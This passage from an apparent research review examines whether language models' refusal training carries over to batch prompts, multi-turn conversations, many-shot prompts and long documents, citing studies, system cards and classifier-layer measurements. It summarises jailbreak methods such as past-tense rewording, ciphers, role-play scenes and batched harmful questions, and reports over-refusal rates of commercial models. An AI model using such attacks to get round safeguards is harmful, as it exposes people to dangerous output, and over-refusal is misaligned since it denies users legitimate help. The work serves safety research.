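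*X-Boundary* (2025) is the closest evidence on the side effects of adding a structure to safety training. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, including harmful conversations in the training data lowered ASR but increased over-refusal. Adding more harmless requests close to the boundary with harmful ones reduced over-refusal but sharply raised the ASR of multi-turn attacks. An extra loss term, meant to separate the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless examples, reduced over-refusal further. A developer therefore has to include these harmless requests and also tune how many there are.

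Automated data generation can also create gaps in coverage. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed their model to refuse each harmful request and stored the refusals as training data. The model failed to refuse 19.9% of the requests on the first attempt, and a standard procedure would have discarded those requests. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the failures to 0.2%. If a developer generated refusals to batch prompts or long conversations and discarded the failures, the missing examples would tend to be those with the input structures where refusals are weakest.

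### Training on the safety of the answer

A developer could try to avoid covering every kind of input by judging the output. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The newer method gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and uses their product as the reward:

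reward = h × s

A response with a severe violation gets s = 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A safe partial answer, or a refusal that offers useful alternatives, can earn a good reward.

The product has a property that should help with batch prompts. The table uses invented scores for a batch of twelve questions, one of them harmful. It compares the rewards when s reflects the worst answer with the rewards when s is an average over all twelve.

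| Reply | h | Reward, worst answer decides s | Reward, s is an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all twelve | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Declines only the harmful one | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Refuses everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the reward for a batch of questions depends on the worst answer, it favours the right reply at any batch size. If the reward is an average over the answers, the model gains nothing by declining the harmful question. OpenAI's rule for severe violations resembles the first case, but only if the scoring model detects the harmful item. The guard models that Kim and colleagues tested often missed such items in lists.

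In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and roughly matched refusal training on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training, and more often found its answers more helpful. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

Yuan and colleagues break down their main results by the user's apparent intent and the kind of harm, not by input structure. Their 9,000 test prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, which presumably includes conversations, but they don't report results for those separately. Indirect evidence is discouraging. GPT-5.3-Chat, a successor of GPT-5, often gave harmful answers to Kim and colleagues' batch prompts. If OpenAI trained that model in the same way, judging outputs did not make up for whatever its training prompts lacked.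 A reward can shape behaviour only on prompts used in training, so this method still needs varied inputs.

### Training models to reason about a policy

Another substitute is to teach a model a written policy and have it reason about each request before answering. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Developers add the policy to the prompt and record the model's reasoning and answer, then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the policy in the prompt. The hope is that a model that works out what a request would lead to will depend less on the request's form.

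Wang, Qin and colleagues tested a related method using the same 5,000 harmful requests as their refusal training. For the 8B model, the attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 4% on published jailbreak prompts, from 58% to 0% on ciphers, from 50% to 17% on past-tense requests and from 92% to 44% on persuasion attacks. This is good evidence that the content of the training replies can partly replace variety in the requests. They also checked mathematics, programming and tool use, but these checks can't show whether the model had become too cautious about sensitive topics.

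They also tried an automated attack that often relies on invented roles and scenes. It succeeded 68% of the time against the reasoning model and 96% against the refusal-trained one. When they put a new guideline about such roles before each request, the rate fell to 14% for the reasoning model and stayed at 96% for the refusal-trained one. They wrote the guideline after studying successful attacks, so 14% is probably optimistic. Still, a developer might be able to cover a new input structure with a written rule instead of thousands of examples. For lists, the rule might be to judge every item separately.

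Reasoning has limits, though. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its policies, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion bypassed refusals on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview by rewording them in the past tense, with 20 attempts per request. Many of the resulting answers were less specific than other models' answers. In the STAR-1 experiments, removing the reasoning from the training data lowered the safety score of Qwen 7B's reasoning version from 93.3% to 79.2%, but raised the ordinary chat version's score from 93.8% to 97.5%. Developers may therefore need different training data for the two kinds of model.

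None of these reasoning experiments varied the number of questions, turns or documents. The closest evidence is Fu, Shahgir and colleagues' test on long texts, in which a STAR-1 model still often answered unsafely when it had to infer the harmful aim. Another substitute is to rewrite the input as one plain request, as Broomfield and colleagues did. This needs no new safety examples, but it has been tested only narrowly.

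### A test of sufficient coverage

An experiment could directly measure how many safety examples a model needs for a given input structure. The experimenter would start with an open model whose refusal training is known or absent, and assemble safety data in six forms: single questions, batch prompts, conversations, many-shot prompts, prompts with retrieved documents, and long texts. The experimenter would then hold out each of the last five forms in turn.

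*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design for models that accept images. Its experiments remove all safety examples in one form, such as requests to locate something in a picture, but keep ordinary examples of that form. The model can still do the task, so a failure to refuse is easier to attribute to the missing safety data. A separate version removes only the harmless counterparts of the safety examples.

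For each held-out structure, the experimenter would add back 0, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 or 3,200 harmful examples, with an equal number of harmless counterparts. The run with zero examples measures transfer, and the later runs show the effect of each increase in coverage. Five structures, eight counts and three repetitions make 120 training runs. Li, Yu and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,400 short examples, so testing the short structures would take little compute, but long texts would take much more.

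The total amount of training has to stay the same across runs. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared sets of 100 to 63,094 preference pairs, but notes that it could not isolate the effect of quantity because the larger sets also involved more training steps. To avoid this, each example in the held-out structure would replace a single-question example with the same request and the same kind of reply. The share of general data would also stay fixed, and the experimenter would repeat a few runs with a different general mix, because the harmless task mattered so much in *Multitask Mayhem*.

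After each run, the experimenter would measure ASR and over-refusal in the held-out structure, using new topics as well as familiar ones. Coverage would count as sufficient at the smallest number of examples that meets two conditions:

- both rates are within three percentage points of the rates for single questions;
- doubling the number of examples changes neither rate by more than three points.

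The model's rates on single questions must also be acceptable, or a model that fails on every structure would pass. A three-point margin requires about 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless test requests per structure if the rates are near 15%. With the number of harmful examples fixed at, say, 400, the experimenter would also halve and double the number of harmless counterparts to see whether the trade-off in *X-Boundary* appears in other structures.

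The tests should include larger batches and higher shot counts than the training data, because refusals carried over to larger batches in Kim and colleagues' experiment but did not carry over reliably to higher shot counts in the experiment by Anil and colleagues. A model that passes with 30 shots should also be tested with several hundred. The final tests would combine structures that appear only separately in the training data, such as a batch of questions in the fifth turn of a conversation.

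## Reports from deployed systems and developers' own tests

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in refusal experiments, often to make refusals fail. Reports from products in daily use can show whether refusals also fail in conversations that nobody designed as a test.

### Long conversations in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about ChatGPT users in distress. It wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT directs a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

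OpenAI's statement is good evidence that safeguards fail in ordinary use, presumably for many people who weren't trying to defeat them. The company had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, and it has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher.

A higher failure rate in long conversations is weaker evidence that length causes the failures, because each additional reply is another chance to fail. If every reply failed independently with a probability of 0.1%, a failure would occur in 0.5% of conversations with five replies and 18% of those with 200, even if the model's safeguards did not degrade. OpenAI's example is stronger evidence, since ChatGPT handles the same subject well early in the conversation and badly later. But by then the user may have reframed the subject, and the model's own earlier replies may be influencing the next one.

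OpenAI could test the effect of conversation history by replaying conversations that went wrong, giving the model the last message alone, then with the ten turns before it, then with the whole conversation. If the model failed only with the whole conversation, the history would be responsible. That still wouldn't show that a gap in the safety data caused the failure, because a long history can also weaken a refusal that the data did cover. Outsiders can't check for a gap because OpenAI has not published its safety data. OpenAI could look for one, but it would need to retrain the model to confirm that the gap caused the failure.

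### Changes since the statement

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Any improvement in those conversations could therefore come from the switch to a different model, even if the original model's refusals carried over no better than before.

OpenAI also updated GPT-5, then its main model. It estimated that, in production traffic, the update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests of the same update, compliance with the standards rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts related to suicide. The failure rates thus fell by 89% and 61%. None of these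 figures separates long conversations from short ones, so they don't show whether the update reduced the weakness OpenAI had described.

OpenAI later addressed long histories more directly with safety summaries, which collect warning signs from a user's conversations and give them to the model as context. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. If these gains are relative, their size in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A 52% gain would raise a rate of 40% to 61%, and a rate of 60% to 91%.

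In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score matters because a false warning sign could lead the model to treat a harmless user as dangerous. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

Like Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting guardrail, the summaries change what the model receives without changing its refusal training. The gains suggest that the model could often respond safely once it had the scattered signs in one place, so developers may not need safety examples of every kind of long conversation. However, the summaries make ChatGPT's behaviour weaker evidence about transfer, since a safe reply after 200 messages may depend on the summary.

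### OpenAI's tests by input structure

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers several input structures. The table summarises the main tests and how Astra compared with earlier OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Input structure | Source of the prompts | Astra's result |
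|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Conversations | Difficult cases based on real use | Equal or better in every category |
| Ambiguous intent | Conversations in which usually no single message reveals the aim | Imitations of high-risk situations | Better on every set |
| Agentic safe completions | Tasks in which the model takes actions, some through plugins | Difficult cases based on real use | Better |
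| Image inputs | Text combined with images | Requests that OpenAI's policies forbid | Generally better |
| Static jailbreaks | A fixed set of prompts | Attack models | Better |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Conversations that adapt to the model's replies | Attack models not used in training | Better |
| Indirect prompt injection | Outside content with hidden instructions for an agent | An automated attacker | Resistance up from 96.23% to 99.79% |

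OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and both jailbreak tests without the classifiers used with the released model, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. OpenAI now trains its models for safe completions, and a safe partial answer counts as a success on the Production Benchmarks, so not all of the results measure refusal.

The choice of prompts probably exaggerates Astra's progress. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and the attack models generated the static jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. A new model that was no safer overall, but failed on different prompts, would look better on both tests. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on these tests don't represent their behaviour in ordinary traffic.

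The multi-turn jailbreak test is the most relevant to transfer. An attack model prompts Astra over several turns, changing its strategy based on Astra's answers. OpenAI then reports the worst case for a given number of attempts, so Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because retries alone can greatly raise an attacker's success rate.

OpenAI regards Astra's improvement as promising evidence that robustness generalises, because the attackers in this test were "quite different" from those used in training. The result supports transfer to new attackers. It supports transfer to a new input structure only if the training attackers sent single prompts rather than holding conversations, and the description fits either case. The test also doesn't establish whether conversations are more dangerous than single prompts, because the static jailbreaks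 used other attackers and didn't adapt to Astra's answers.

Indirect prompt injection, like retrieval, places outside content in the input, but tests of it measure a different behaviour. The harmful instruction is in that content, while the user's own request is legitimate. A high score therefore doesn't rule out the problem in An and colleagues' experiment, where harmless documents weakened refusals of users' harmful requests. The score is also an average per query. If queries are independent, 99.79% resistance would leave a 19% chance of at least one failure in 100 queries, compared with 98% at the earlier rate.

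OpenAI's published contents list for the card has no heading for batch prompts, many-shot prompts or harmful requests in long documents under safety, robustness or health. OpenAI may have included such prompts in its broader tests, since attack models can choose their own methods. But an average over many kinds of attack could hide a failure in one structure. GPT-5.3-Chat, an earlier OpenAI model, resisted most of the attacks Kim and colleagues tried but still often answered harmful questions sent in batches.

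The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for static ones. It also lists mental-health tests in which a simulated user pressures the model. Multi-turn conversations have thus become a regular part of OpenAI's published tests.

Good results for one model don't guarantee good results for the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, OpenAI observed that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. Moving the boundary makes a model more cautious about certain subjects, which may help in every input structure. But it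 doesn't identify the structures where resistance had declined, and it can increase refusals of legitimate requests on the same subjects.

### Three layers that can refuse

A user who gets no answer from a commercial service usually can't tell whether an input classifier blocked the request, the model refused, or an output filter removed the answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguished these cases using the technical information returned with each response, such as error codes and the stated reason for stopping.

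The study sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models in August 2026. Most of the prompts were harmless but looked suspicious, and 601 were harmful. A written reply counted as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one.

| Model | Refusals written by the model | Requests blocked by a classifier or policy check | Blocks as a share of both |
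|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 790 | 794 | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,029 | 146 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, together | 2,272 | 57 | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,599 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,990 | 0 | 0% |

Output filters acted only four times, three times on Gemini 3.1 Pro and once on Haiku 4.5.

For Opus 5, the classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for 73.7% of the measured over-refusal. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the six models when only written refusals were counted, but the third highest, 23.6%, when blocks were included. Changing the model's safety data would address only the model's own refusals, which were the smaller share.

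The way blocked prompts are counted also affects measurements of safety. Of the harmful HarmBench prompts sent to Opus 5, the classifier blocked 34.6% and the model refused another 59.7% in writing. A researcher could report a refusal rate of 60% by counting only written refusals, 91% by excluding blocked prompts from the total, or 94% by counting both blocks and written refusals. Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% in writing, so Opus 5 would look far less safe under the first method but only about four points behind under the third.

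Jordan's conclusion that about half of Opus 5's refusals never reached the model is slightly too strong, because the classifier could also stop a response after the model had begun writing it. More importantly, a block doesn't show what the model would have done without the classifier. Opus 5 might have answered all the blocked OR-Bench-Hard prompts or refused all of them, so its own over-refusal rate could be anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6%.

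An outside tester can tell whether the model or its classifiers are behind a refusal only with access to a version that has the classifiers turned off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had such access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with requests about evading biological screening. With OpenAI's full safeguards, every version refused these requests throughout the assessment. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions.

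After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The repair may have been a change of settings rather than new refusal training, because SecureBio received new configurations within a week of its preliminary findings and describes the tested variants as sharing one underlying checkpoint. Such a setting is possible, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to adopt a stricter refusal boundary for users flagged as high-risk. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently for different users.

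These layers make refusals harder to interpret than harmful answers. If a service refuses a harmful request in an unfamiliar structure, any one of the layers could be responsible, but a harmful answer means that every layer has failed, including the model's own refusal. Kim and colleagues' results for batch prompts on commercial models are therefore evidence about the models themselves, while the low success rates of many-shot prompts on the same models may reflect filters.

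### One earlier turn

Jordan's main experiment measured how a single earlier exchange changes a model's own refusals. Each of its 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one least deserves its reputation. Nine commercial models received each question alone and after several kinds of first turn, with ten repetitions. The table shows how often six of the models answered.

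| Model | Question alone | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

First asking a harmless question about the same type of institution made all nine models less likely to answer the real question, by 17.8 percentage points on average. An extra turn can therefore make refusal more likely, whereas mismatched generalization would predict less refusal if the extra turn were unfamiliar.

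First refusing a larger version of the request more than doubled Opus 5's rate of answering but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to nearly zero, although the two had started at similar rates. Part of the effect came from having refused anything at all. After refusing an unrelated request, five models answered less often, which is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem about earlier refusals. Contrary to the theorem, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered more often, by 17 and 11 percentage points.

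These questions were harmless and all had the same form. Jordan also selected them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once in a preliminary test, though the main experiment measured every starting rate again. On requests from public collections that six of the models sometimes refused, the harmless first turn had little effect, and having a model refuse a larger version first produced no reliable gain in any of them. Changing what a request asked for had a much larger effect. Jordan had 265 of these requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead of usable material such as instructions or code, and the models consistently answered 263 of the rewrites.

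The experiment shows that a single earlier exchange can change whether commercial models refuse or answer the same words. It doesn't identify the cause, because the three companies' safety data are unknown and their models differ in many other ways. The two-turn conversations were also much shorter than the extended ones in OpenAI's statement. Eight of the nine models were available only in versions that their developers could change without notice, so a repeat of the experiment might test different models under the same names.

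Developers could make such results much easier to interpret. They could send the same harmful requests alone, in batches, after long documents and late in conversations, with the classifiers on and with them off. For each structure, they could publish the number of requests that each layer stopped and the number of safety examples with that structure in the training data. A structure with few examples and many failures would be a good candidate for a retraining experiment.
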